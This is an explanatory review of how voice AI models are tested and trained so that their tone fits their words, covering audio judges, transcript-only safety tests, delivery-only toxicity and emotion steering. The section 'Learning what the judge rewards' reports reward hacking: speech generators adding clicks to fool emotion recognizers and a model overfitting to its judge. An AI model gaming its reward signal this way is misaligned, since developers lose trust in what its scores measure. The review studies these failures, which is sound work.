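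A judge's verdict shouldn't depend on changes unrelated to how well the delivery fits the words. The developer can test this by swapping the order of two recordings, adding a false label, or making one recording louder. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) studies whether judges mistake acoustic features such as loudness for quality, and *StanceBench* (2026) applies controlled changes to recordings that judges rate for the speaker's attitude toward the listener. Swapping the order is the easiest check, and some judges fail it completely. When Park and colleagues joined two clips into one recording, a version of Qwen3-Omni chose the same position every time, regardless of which clip was there.

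As with emotion recognizers, the test recordings should come from the model under evaluation, and people should rate the same clips. Each property also needs its own test. In Park and colleagues' experiments, Audio Flamingo 3 picked the angry clip over the neutral one 95 percent of the time, but when choosing between a clean recording and a noisy one, it always picked whichever came first.

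## Safety tests that read only the transcript

Before releasing a voice model, a developer tests whether it gives dangerous, abusive or otherwise harmful answers. The tests could cover how the model sounds, but grading a transcript is much easier because the developer already has prompts and classifiers for text chatbots. Grading the audio is also less reliable, since a model used as the judge may infer the tone from the words rather than the sound.

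### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

In 2024, OpenAI adapted many of GPT-4o's spoken tests from existing text tests. OpenAI's text-to-speech system, Voice Engine, converted the written prompts to speech, and GPT-4o answered in speech. OpenAI scored only the words of the answer, except in tests of the sound itself, such as those for voice cloning.

One of these tests measured how often GPT-4o avoided producing content that OpenAI prohibits. The model scored 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio. On a companion test of whether it answered harmless requests instead of refusing them, it scored 0.81 in text and 0.82 in audio. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained into the model's text carried over to speech. That conclusion is fair for the model's words, but a text classifier graded the audio from transcripts, so a refusal spoken with a sneer would have received the same score as one spoken neutrally.

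OpenAI also moderated live conversations by running its existing text classifier on transcripts of what the user and the model said, and it blocked the model's output in certain high-severity categories. It restricted erotic and violent speech as well, reasoning that such content may be more evocative or harmful aloud than in writing. But the safeguard it described for this risk checked only the transcript of the user's request. That check would not have caught the model answering an innocent question in a sexual voice.

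A few safeguards did use the sound, including filters that blocked music and the classifier that stopped the model if it left its approved voice. OpenAI also acknowledged that generated audio may have properties that the text doesn't capture, such as background noises, sound effects and an unexpected voice. An unsuitable tone would be another, though OpenAI didn't mention it.

OpenAI noted that the synthetic prompts also might not represent the intonation and emotion of real users, or the noise and interruptions of real calls. The model may reply differently to a crying user who mentions self-harm than to the same words read calmly by Voice Engine. Testers also found anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safety training was less effective when the user's audio was noisy, echoing or low-quality, or when someone interrupted the model.

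### GPT-Live's newer tests

For the release of GPT-Live in July 2026, OpenAI designed new tests around the way people use voice models. One set starts from recordings of users who had agreed to share their conversations, and the other from prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted to speech. Both sets concentrate on cases that the older models behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode handled badly or seemed likely to, so the scores don't estimate how often GPT-Live fails in ordinary use. The table shows OpenAI's published results for GPT-Live-1 and the model it replaced. Higher scores are better.

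| Category | User recordings: older model | User recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: older model | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
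| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 improved in every category on the synthetic prompts. On the user recordings, its score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, though OpenAI says the drop is not statistically significant. OpenAI warns that failures in the recordings can be subtler than those in the synthetic set, because real conversations are longer and more ambiguous.

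None of the scores measures tone. OpenAI says it transcribes the user recordings, generates the model's response and evaluates that response for safety. It doesn't say whether the evaluator receives the response as text or audio, or whether the model receives the original recording or only the transcript. Even if the evaluator received audio, a single score per category wouldn't separate bad delivery from bad wording.

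Leaving out the audio matters most when testing for emotional reliance. Suppose a lonely user is wondering whether to phone her sister, and the assistant replies, "You should call her. I'll be here when you get back." The words encourage her to talk to someone else, but a hurt, pleading voice could make her feel guilty for hanging up. An evaluator who read only the transcript would approve the reply however it was spoken.

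OpenAI also had internal and external testers try to provoke failures in several languages, covering risks including impersonation, scams and manipulation, emotional reliance and what OpenAI calls "child-coded voice". People who talk to a model can notice a tone that a transcript omits, but OpenAI gave no figures from these sessions. During live use, automated checks on both sides of the conversation can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. OpenAI doesn't specify whether these checks use the audio.

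### What Google published

Google released less information about the safety of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the model that came closest to the human range of pitch in SPEARBench. Its March model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), lists six kinds of content that Google's policies are meant to prevent, such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous medical advice. The card mentions automated tests, human evaluations and a review before release, but it gives no safety scores and doesn't explain how spoken replies were graded.

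The scores Google did publish measure capability. According to Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the model scored 36.1 percent on a test of long spoken conversations, 95.9 percent on questions about audio recordings and 90.8 percent on a travel-booking task. None of these tests checks whether the voice suits the words.

For the most severe risks, Google DeepMind relied on its evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model that had not reached Google's danger thresholds. This shortcut is sensible for risks such as help with a cyberattack, since a less capable model should be less useful to an attacker. It works less well for risks that come from the voice, because a model can sound manipulative without being very capable.

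Google has been more open about faults in the sound of its translation model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that voices can be inconsistent and may shift after long pauses, and that the model may get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. Another version of the document, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, adds that a voice may change gender. If the translator gives a doctor and a patient the same voice, a listener could attribute an answer to the wrong person even though every word is correct. Google lists these faults without saying how often they occur.

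Google's practice may have changed since March. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) announced a newer generation of voice models in September, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists a separate card for that generation.

### Harm in the delivery alone

The largest collection of speech that is harmful only because of its delivery comes from research on online abuse. In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) assembled 32,561 English clips and labelled each one as safe or toxic. They also recorded whether each toxic clip was toxic because of its words, its delivery or both.

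| Source of toxicity | Clips |
|---|---|
| Words only | 6,953 |
| Delivery only | 6,728 |
| Both | 2,551 |
| None (safe) | 16,329 |

Even a perfect transcript check would pass all 6,728 clips in the second row. These clips fall under sarcasm, horror or sexual content. For example, moaning can make a clip sexually explicit even when its words are not. Ba and colleagues found no consistent pattern of delivery-only toxicity in other categories, such as discrimination or violence.

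Most of these clips are synthetic. Ba and colleagues had GPT-4o write emotionally charged sentences with no explicit language, then used the text-to-speech tool DubbingX to voice them as characters likely to sound menacing, mocking or sexual. Two experts labelled all the clips, with good agreement (0.82 out of a possible 1). None of the clips is a reply from a voice assistant, so the dataset shows what kinds of harm a transcript check would miss, but not how often an assistant causes them.

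The labels are also broad, and the clips have no surrounding conversation. A sarcastic remark that counts as toxic in isolation may be welcome between friends, and a frightening voice suits a ghost story. An assistant's delivery would be at fault if it fell outside what the context allows, such as telling a nervous user "I'm sure you'll do brilliantly" in a mocking voice.

Replacing the transcript check with a general audio model might not help much. Ba and colleagues asked three such models whether the toxicity in a clip came from the words, the delivery or both. GPT-4o Audio's answers about delivery were right for 71.5 percent of clips, which seems respectable. But delivery contributed to the toxicity of only 28.5 percent of the clips in the dataset, so a model that never blamed the delivery would do just as well. A more informative measure is the F1 score:

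F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score combines precision, the share of a model's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases it finds. On detecting toxicity in the delivery, GPT-4o Audio had an F1 score of 0.32 out of 100, Qwen2-Audio 3.79 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 19.57. These are older models, and newer ones make better use of sound.

A detector that Ba and colleagues trained for the task scored 83.30. But its training and test clips came from the same sources, so it may partly have learned to recognize the DubbingX characters.

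Until automatic detectors are more reliable, a developer could have people listen to a random sample of replies whose transcripts passed. If careful listeners found no harmful delivery in 300 replies, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent on those prompts.

### The case for testing the words

Developers have good reason to test the words first, because some content is dangerous in any voice, such as instructions for making a weapon or a stranger's home address. Most of the categories in OpenAI's tests cover this kind of content, at least in part.

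The human speech that Ba and colleagues collected also suggests that harm usually comes from the words. They screened about 297,000 recordings, including audiobooks, interviews and television dialogue, and labelled 9,921 as toxic. Their counts imply that only about 320 of these, or 3 percent, were toxic through delivery alone. The true share may be higher, because two audio language models did the first screening and one was a version of Qwen2-Audio, which rarely detects toxic delivery.

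OpenAI's study of political persuasion is the best direct evidence that a synthetic voice isn't unusually persuasive. Testers of GPT-4o had worried that false information might be more persuasive when spoken, especially if the model sounded emotive or emphatic. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races and measured changes in their hypothetical party preferences. Some listened to an audio clip made by GPT-4o or a person, and others had a conversation with GPT-4o or a person.

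OpenAI reports that GPT-4o's clips had 78 percent of the persuasive effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65 percent of the effect of human conversations. A week later, the effect was 0.8 percent for the AI conversations and −0.72 percent for the AI clips, so little of it seems to have lasted. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's voice as low, using thresholds it had set in advance.

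The text version's slightly higher rating doesn't show that speech makes the model less persuasive, because the two studies used different methods. The text study measured opinions on selected political topics and compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers.

The voice study is reassuring about GPT-4o's overall ability to persuade, but it didn't isolate the effect of delivery. The human and AI versions could differ in both wording and voice, and OpenAI describes no condition in which participants heard the same words in different tones. The published result, that GPT-4o's audio had 78 percent of the human effect, is therefore compatible with its voice making the scripts either more or less persuasive. If the scripts would have had 60 percent of the human effect when read aloud by a person, GPT-4o's voice made them 30 percent more persuasive (0.78 / 0.60 =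 1.3). If they would have matched the human effect, its voice made them 22 percent less persuasive.

To find out, a researcher could record one script in a calm, an urgent and a warm voice, randomly assign listeners to the versions, and give another group only the text. This would also test the concern about emotive speech, which OpenAI's study didn't address directly. Delivery might also affect more than political opinion. A pleading tone might do little to change someone's vote but still keep a lonely user talking, or persuade a worried one to reveal a password.

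OpenAI's GPT-Live card contains no comparable study. For GPT-4o, OpenAI assessed persuasion as one of four risk categories under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. By July 2026, the framework no longer listed persuasion, and its categories were biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

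## Training delivery to fit the words

If a model says kind things in a flat or cheerful voice, developers can try to correct its delivery through training. Researchers have tried this at different points in the system, depending on where they assume the right tone gets lost. SASLM, short for Self-Aware Speech Language Model, changes how the backbone's hidden states reach the speech head. ParaS2S has a model answer aloud many times and rewards the replies that a judge scores highly. EmoOmni has the backbone write instructions for the tone before the speech head generates any audio.

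### Extracting a tone from hidden states

SASLM's developers, Wang and colleagues, assume that the backbone already determines a suitable tone but stores it in hidden states, mixed with information about the words. The speech head receives the words separately as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each text token regardless of context). SASLM therefore passes each hidden state through an information bottleneck, a small network that learns to keep what improves the sound and drop the rest. Wang and colleagues call the result the intent.

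Let E be the embeddings of the reply, H the hidden states, Z the intent, F the embeddings after the intent has adjusted them, R the features of the user's audio, and S the speech. Ideally, training would maximize

I(F; S | R) − β I(Z; E)

The first term is large when F helps to predict the recorded speech. The second penalizes an intent that merely repeats which words are coming, and β sets the balance. I(Z; E) is too hard to compute, but the intent depends on the words only through the hidden states, so

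I(Z; E) ≤ I(Z; H)

Wang and colleagues penalize an upper estimate of I(Z; H) instead. This is stricter than the ideal because it penalizes any information the intent retains from the hidden states, which is then worth keeping only if it improves the speech enough. In the penalty, they also assume that the intent at each token is close to 0.95 times the previous one, which discourages sudden jumps in tone between words. The objective contains no emotion labels, although the team used them to synthesize training speech.

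The intent z then adjusts the embedding e of each token:

f = (1 + γ(z)) ⊙ (e − μ) / σ + δ(z)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in e, and the learned functions γ and δ scale and shift those numbers. Both functions start at zero, so the speech head uses only the words at first and gradually learns to use the intent.

In the final stage of training, the model scores its own speech.

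1. The model writes a reply to a spoken question and speaks it 32 times. A separate text-to-speech system reads out the same reply without access to the conversation.
2. From the user's speech and the text of the reply, the model writes criteria for emotion, prosody and naturalness.
3. It gives each recording 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion and adds up the scores. If its own transcription of a recording has a word error rate above 20 percent, that recording gets 0 in total.
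4. The best recordings that beat the text-to-speech reading become preferred examples, and the worst of those that score below it become rejected ones. Training makes the preferred examples more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

Every recording of a reply has the same words, so a model that inferred the tone from the words would tend to score all the recordings equally. The question would then drop out of training, which wastes an example but doesn't reward the wrong tone.

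### What each part of SASLM adds

Wang and colleagues tested SASLM on EchoMind, a benchmark of empathetic spoken dialogue. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how well the delivery suited the conversation on a scale of 1 to 5.

| System | Word error rate | Pitch variation | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, a commercial model | 1.12% | 68.6 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini-TTS, told which style to use | 7.63% | 70.4 | 4.41 |
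| SASLM | 4.56% | 63.4 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.76% | 49.8 | 4.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 3-billion-parameter version | 4.14% | 42.9 | 3.79 |

SASLM did better than Qwen3-Omni, which is ten times its size. It also scored 0.54 points higher than the small Qwen2.5-Omni, whose Thinker it uses as its backbone. The next table breaks down that gain. The speech head also received the user's audio in every version except the one marked.

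| Version of SASLM | Word error rate | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings only | 3.61% | 4.17 |
| Hidden states added to the embeddings | 8.29% | 4.20 |
| Hidden states scale and shift the embeddings | 6.50% | 4.22 |
| With the bottleneck | 4.74% | 4.31 |
| With the bottleneck, without the user's audio | 4.19% | 4.21 |
| With the bottleneck and self-scoring | 4.56% | 4.33 |
| With the bottleneck and scoring by a 30-billion-parameter model | 4.21% | 4.38 |

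A version that gave its speech head no hidden states reached 4.17. About 0.38 of the 0.54 points therefore came from the new speech head and its training, 0.14 from the bottleneck and the way the intent adjusts the embeddings, and 0.02 from self-scoring. The bottleneck did solve a problem, because adding raw hidden states more than doubled the word errors and hardly improved the rating. But the bottleneck made little difference without the user's audio.

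The bottleneck doesn't explain SASLM's more varied pitch either. Before self-scoring, the version with word embeddings had slightly more pitch variation (60.4) than the version with the bottleneck (58.4).

Three people also compared SASLM with two other systems on emotion, prosody and sound quality. Against Qwen3-Omni, SASLM's wins exceeded its losses by 14.2 percentage points. Against GPT-4o-mini-TTS, its losses exceeded its wins by 16.7 points, partly because its voice sometimes broke or turned breathy. These results agree with Gemini's ranking. But the listeners heard only the finished version of SASLM, so the evidence for the bottleneck itself is a difference of about a tenth of a point in an audio judge's ratings.

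### Rewarding whole replies

Yang and colleagues, who developed ParaS2S, blame the training data. Spoken dialogue datasets rarely show how the answer to a question should change with the speaker's tone. To address this, they use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and becomes more likely to give the kinds that earn a high reward.

The researchers started with Kimi-Audio, an open audio-native model. Its replies ignored the user's tone so consistently that there was little good behaviour to reward, so they first fine-tuned it on example replies. For each example, a text model wrote the words and chose a tone, text-to-speech software produced several readings, and people picked the good ones.

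The staged judge, which converts both voices to text before scoring, was too slow to use during training. Yang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer up to 10,000 prompts 32 times each and scored the answers with the judge. They then trained Qwen2.5-Omni to predict the score, from 1 to 5, directly from the recordings of the user and the reply, and used that prediction as the reward, r.

The learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares eight replies to the same prompt:

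A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the rewards are 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. Training then makes the reply with a reward of 5 more likely (A = 2) and the replies with a reward of 2 less likely (A = −1). A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Without it, the model's general conversational ability fell sharply.

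The table shows scores from the staged judge and from ten people who hadn't worked on the project. The people rated a smaller sample of prompts.

| System | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 2.35 | 2.70 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 3.03 | 3.23 |
| Cascaded system that ignores the user's tone | 3.18 | 3.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.37 | 3.54 |
| Kimi-Audio after fine-tuning | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Kimi-Audio after fine-tuning and GRPO | 4.38 | 4.30 |
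| Cascaded system given the user's true emotion or other trait | 4.73 | 4.92 |

GRPO improved on fine-tuning by 11 percent according to the judge and 8 percent according to the people. It also needed fewer examples. A model trained on 20 hours of example replies and then with GRPO beat one trained on 100 hours of examples alone.

These scores cover words and voice together, so they don't measure how much the delivery alone improved. Better wording probably accounts for much of the gain. Yang and colleagues chose questions whose answer depends on how the user sounds, such as praise that could be sincere or sarcastic. Their judge also agreed with experts nearly as well without a description of the reply's tone as with one.

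A reward can be designed to isolate delivery. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) trains on pairs of recordings with identical text and prefers the one whose emotion is closer to a human speaker's. *EchoChat* scores the content from 0 to 5 and the fit of the voice as 0 or 1, then combines them:

reward = w₁ × content / 5 + w₂ × voice, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

Scoring words and delivery separately lets a developer see which is improving, but a reply with excellent words can still get a decent total score when its delivery doesn't fit them.

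### Writing the tone down

*EmoOmni* argues that delivery fails to match the words because emotional detail gets lost when hidden states are the only link between the Thinker and the Talker. Its Thinker, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni, receives video and audio of the user. It describes the user's emotion, infers what the user wants, plans a strategy and writes the reply. A small language model turns the strategy into instructions for the voice, such as to use a playful, exaggerated tone. The Talker, a text-to-speech system, then reads the reply in that style.

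In *JoyAI-Talker*, the Talker receives only text, so when it delivers a condolence cheerfully, a developer can read any instructions the Thinker gave it. If the Thinker gave none, the Talker infers a style from the text.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how well the emotion in each spoken reply suited the user, on a scale from 0 to 2. On Chinese clips, EmoOmni scored 1.67 and the original Qwen2.5-Omni 1.20. On English clips from *Friends*, the scores were 1.36 and 0.93. For another test on the Chinese clips, the researchers kept EmoOmni's Thinker but swapped the speech head.

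| Speech head | Emotion suits the user | Follows instructions | Content suits the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llasa-3B, which can't take instructions | 1.61 | 1.30 | 1.71 |
| VoiceSculptor | 1.64 | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| EmoOmni's own Talker, based on VoiceSculptor | 1.67 | 1.57 | 1.75 |
| Seed-TTS-2.0 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.79 |

The speech heads that followed instructions better also got higher emotion scores, and the researchers conclude that the speech head is a significant bottleneck. Its role seems more modest than that, because replacing a speech head that couldn't take instructions with the best one added only 0.15 points. When the researchers instead kept EmoOmni's Talker and changed the model that wrote the reply and instructions, scores ranged from 1.05 to 1.87.

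The judge's scores may also understate the effect of the voice. The researchers acknowledge that the meaning of the words affects Gemini's scores for following instructions. The last column shows the voice affecting the content score, which rose from 1.71 to 1.79 although the Thinker's text stayed the same. Clearer pronunciation might explain some of that rise, but the judge doesn't seem to separate words from voice cleanly.

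Twenty people rated the emotion of spoken replies from seven systems on the same scale. They gave EmoOmni 1.56 and Qwen2.5-Omni 1.03, and their ratings put all seven in the same order as Gemini's. They didn't compare the speech heads.

### Where the tone gets lost

If the assistant in the condolence example detects the user's grief but its speech head still sounds cheerful, SASLM and EmoOmni both address the fault. They differ on whether a learned list of numbers or a written instruction carries the tone better. A list of numbers can change with every word and doesn't require words for tones, while a person can read and correct an instruction. If the assistant never detected the grief in the user's voice, a better connection to the speech head won't help much. Rewarding suitable replies might help, as might EmoOmni's step of describing the user's emotion first.

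The ParaS2S results suggest that failing to detect cues in the user's voice is a larger problem than failing to produce the right tone, at least on questions chosen to depend on the user's voice. The highest-scoring system was a cascaded one that received the correct label for the user and passed written style instructions to text-to-speech software. Given the correct label, written instructions were enough to convey the tone well.

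### Learning what the judge rewards

The main weakness of training against a judge is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The clearest evidence comes from text-to-speech, where *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examined a method that trains a speech generator to score well on an emotion recognizer. The generator learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p" and "t", which the recognizer misclassified as emotion. Twenty Mandarin speakers rated the results from 1 to 5.

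| Training | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original system | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional speech | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Reward from an ordinary recognizer | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Reward from a more robust recognizer | 3.78 | 3.81 |

Training with the ordinary recognizer made speech more emotional but less natural than plain fine-tuning did, though the margins of error for naturalness overlap. This training was meant to correct the emotion, but it also added sounds with no basis in the words, which is another kind of mismatch. The more robust recognizer was harder to fool because it had been trained with blended recordings, less certain labels and small disturbances to its internal features.

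GRPO, the method ParaS2S uses, can fail in the same way. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026), a model was rewarded for resembling experts who spoke slowly for older listeners. It paused too much and stretched its speech, and older adults rated the result among the worst.

Rewarding a speech model for accurate words can make its delivery flatter. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, used GRPO to make a Korean text-to-speech system easier for software to transcribe. Its character error rate fell from 2.90 to 2.20 percent, the best of any system tested, but its pitch became nearly monotone. In blind comparisons by 27 listeners, its Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, fell from 1150 to 754, a gap at which listeners would choose the original about 91 percent of the time. When the system was instead trained on 200 human preferences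 per round, its rating rose to 1190 after two rounds but fell to 1064 after a third.

SASLM avoids some of this danger because it uses word errors only to exclude unintelligible recordings and doesn't reward clarity beyond that. Yang and colleagues mention that Qwen2.5-Omni's developers used word error rate as a preference signal, which might partly explain the model's narrow pitch range. *EmphTTS* (2026) keeps GRPO but adds a reward for emphasis to prevent monotone speech.

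The ParaS2S ratings contain a faint sign that the model trained with GRPO overfit to the judge. The judge scored that model higher than people did, at 4.38 against 4.30, while people gave the six other systems in that table higher scores than the judge did. The difference is small and people rated fewer prompts, so it could be chance. Most of the improvement also appeared in the human ratings, so the model hadn't simply learned to exploit the judge's errors.

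### Grading one's own speech

A model that scores its own recordings can't correct a tone it fails to detect. If SASLM produced a condolence in a bright tone and classified that tone as warm, it could mark the recording as preferred and learn to repeat the mistake. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) found a similar weakness when audio models checked written reasoning about recordings. Some, including Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, judged their own reasoning less accurately than other models' reasoning.

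Wang and colleagues tested SASLM's scores by having annotators compare pairs of recordings without knowing which had scored higher. The annotators generally preferred the higher-scoring recording. The larger scorer matched human preferences more closely and led to more improvement, so a stronger, separate judge seems worth the extra resources. ParaS2S already trains Kimi-Audio with a reward model based on Qwen2.5-Omni, which should reduce the mistakes the two models have in common but may not eliminate them.

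EmoOmni has a related problem because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote much of the reasoning in its training data and then graded the finished model. Gemini gave EmoOmni's written response strategies 1.99 out of 2 on the Chinese clips, compared with 1.86 for the larger Qwen3-Omni Thinking model. Some of that lead may come from phrasing familiar to Gemini. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that text judges usually favour replies from their own model or model family, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that this bias can inflate rewards during training regardless of output quality. When people rated the spoken replies, Qwen3-Omni Thinking scored higher than EmoOmni, 1.68 to 1.56, with both using EmoOmni's Talker.

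Newer judges may make reward hacking easier to spot. *REAL* (2026) trains a judge of generated speech to link its verdict to particular parts of the recording. This improved its accuracy at choosing the better of two recordings by 16 and 11 percentage points on two test sets. If such a judge linked a verdict of sadness to a mouth click, a developer could catch the error before using the judge's scores as a reward. But a judge can also learn a shortcut during training. In *GSRM* (2026), a speech judge trained with reinforcement learning to match human ratings ended up giving nearly every recording the same score.

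None of the listening tests for SASLM, ParaS2S or EmoOmni compared the same words spoken before and after training. A developer could run that test by having both versions of a model read a fixed set of replies and asking listeners to choose the better delivery. The listeners would know the conversation but not which version they were hearing. They should also report clicks, odd pauses and other unwanted additions, because a model can introduce these while improving its emotion score.

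## How speech generators represent emotion

SASLM's design assumes that hidden states contain a suitable tone that a network can separate from the words. Researchers can test assumptions like this by examining the internal representations of a speech generator. If the generator represents vocal emotion separately from the words, something could change the emotion alone, and a condolence could sound cheerful with the same words.

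Most of the evidence comes from text-to-speech systems such as CosyVoice2 and IndexTTS2, which work in two stages. A language model predicts audio tokens from the text and a reference recording of a voice. A second network, trained with flow matching, then refines random noise step by step into a detailed description of the sound. Like the speech head of an audio-native model, the first stage turns text into audio tokens. But it is given the words to speak and has no user to respond to, so it can't show what a backbone contributes to the tone. Two studies from 2026 tested audio-native models, but their results were less clear.

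### Computing a steering direction

To find a direction for "happy", a researcher runs happy and neutral recordings through the model, averages the hidden states at one layer for each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(h | happy) − mean(h | neutral)

If both groups contain the same speakers saying the same sentences, most of what they share cancels out. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, averaging (4, 1, 2) for happy speech and (1, 1, 3) for neutral speech. The direction would be (3, 0, −1). While the model generates new speech, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to each hidden state:

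h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025) derived directions from pairs of neutral and emotional recordings and applied them in the flow-matching stage. *CoCoEmo* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) steered the language model instead. It also rescaled h′ to the length of h, so that steering changed the hidden state's direction but not its length. Its steering directions came from acted recordings matched by speaker and, where possible, by sentence. Probes separated the emotions best in layers 10 to 17 of CosyVoice2's 24 layers, and the team steered layers 14 and 17.

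### When the text suggests another emotion

Wang, Tan and colleagues then tested what happens when the requested emotion doesn't fit the text. They used 2,164 lines from IEMOCAP, a collection of two-person conversations, and took the emotion that annotators heard in each recording as the target. Software estimated the valence and arousal of the text, and annotators had already rated both for the voice. With every value between 0 and 1, the mismatch was the distance between the two:

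d = √[(valence of text − valence of voice)² + (arousal of text − arousal of voice)²]

A distance below 0.14 counted as a low mismatch, and 0.42 or more as a high one. A line that reads as cheerful but was originally spoken in despair would have a high mismatch.

The systems spoke each line using a neutral reference voice. CosyVoice2 spoke with no emotional guidance, with a written instruction such as "Say it in a happy tone", or with steering. IndexTTS2 used its built-in emotion control, a list of eight weights, instead of the written instruction. The table shows the average probability that emotion2vec gave to the target emotion.

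| System and control | Low mismatch | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2, none | 0.394 | 0.328 | 0.197 |
| CosyVoice2, written instruction | 0.649 | 0.566 | 0.436 |
| CosyVoice2, steering at α = 3 | 0.515 | 0.446 | 0.332 |
| CosyVoice2, steering at α = 6 | 0.638 | 0.576 | 0.504 |
| IndexTTS2, none | 0.377 | 0.326 | 0.318 |
| IndexTTS2, emotion weights | 0.671 | 0.632 | 0.667 |
| IndexTTS2, steering at α = 6 | 0.628 | 0.626 | 0.681 |

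Without guidance, CosyVoice2's score for the target emotion halved between low and high mismatch, which is consistent with the text setting the tone by default. The written instruction raised the score at every level of mismatch, but the score still fell by a third from low to high. Scores with steering also fell, by about a fifth at the stronger setting. Steering always scored higher than no guidance, but it clearly beat the written instruction only when the mismatch was high. On a second measure, how closely the emotion resembled that of the original recording, strong steering beat the instruction at every level.

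The text therefore affects the voice in CosyVoice2, and a written request doesn't fully override that effect. IndexTTS2's emotion weights, however, worked almost as well at high mismatch as at low, and steering improved on them by only 0.014. A separate input for emotion can apparently limit the text's effect on the voice, so the size of that effect depends on the system's design.

This makes the cheerful condolence more puzzling, because its words should make the voice sadder. Something else would have to override their effect, such as a prompt for a cheerful style or a preset voice that always sounds bright. No one has measured how strongly the words affect the tone of voice in an audio-native model.

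Some of the decline may come from the measurement, because emotion2vec responds to the words as well as the voice, and it misclassified a lot of generated speech in Ge and colleagues' tests. Between 10 and 13 people rated how natural the speech sounded, but they didn't judge whether it conveyed the requested emotion. At high mismatch, they gave strong steering 4.40 out of 5 and the written instruction 4.23. The instruction produced fewer word errors at high mismatch, 4.0 percent against 8.7 percent with strong steering and 9.2 percent with no guidance.

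### One feature or many

Subtracting averages always yields a single direction, even if "happy" consists of several independent changes. A sparse autoencoder can separate them. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state x from a few of them:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training forces almost all the activities to zero, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific. A researcher can find out what a feature responds to, then raise its activity during generation and listen for a change.

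In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to steer CosyVoice3. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 50 could be active at each token. Raising one feature increased the average probability of laughter, as scored by software, from 0.015 to 0.791 across 40 voices and 10 texts. Adjusting another changed the speaking rate, so that speech lasting about 4 seconds took 10.6 seconds at one extreme and 2.8 at the other. Changing a single feature can therefore be enough to add a laugh to a sentence that gives no reason for one. At least one other feature also responded to laughter, so there may be more than one that can produce it.

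For emotion and accent, Koriagin and colleagues report how well features recognize the property, not how well they produce it. They trained probes to tell laughing, emotional or accented recordings from neutral ones, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes using the whole hidden state scored almost 1 from the eighth layer onward. A single feature carried much of the information, but not all of it. Probes using only the best feature scored 0.93 for laughter and averaged 0.93 across four emotions and 0.92 across eleven accents, each at its best layer.

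These scores are probably too high. All the neutral clips came from one collection, while the laughing, emotional and accented clips came from three others, so a probe could partly rely on differences in recording conditions. Two of the accents also had only one speaker each.

The same dictionary roughly shows how separate text and speech are. Koriagin and colleagues classified each feature by whether it was most active on text tokens, speech tokens or both. At layer 12, 47 percent of features were mixed, but by layer 20 only 4 percent were, and 74 percent were speech features. Many of the speech features represent sounds such as "k", so the split between text and speech features does not separate words from delivery.

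In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied emotion more directly in IndexTTS2. They generated the same sentences in the same voices with neutral and emotional style references, then selected the six features whose activity increased most often for each emotion. The sets for anger, happiness and sadness had no features in common. A single feature could steer happiness, while steering anger and sadness worked better with several at once. One feature raised the average pitch by 23 hertz and made the voice louder without significantly changing the duration of the speech.

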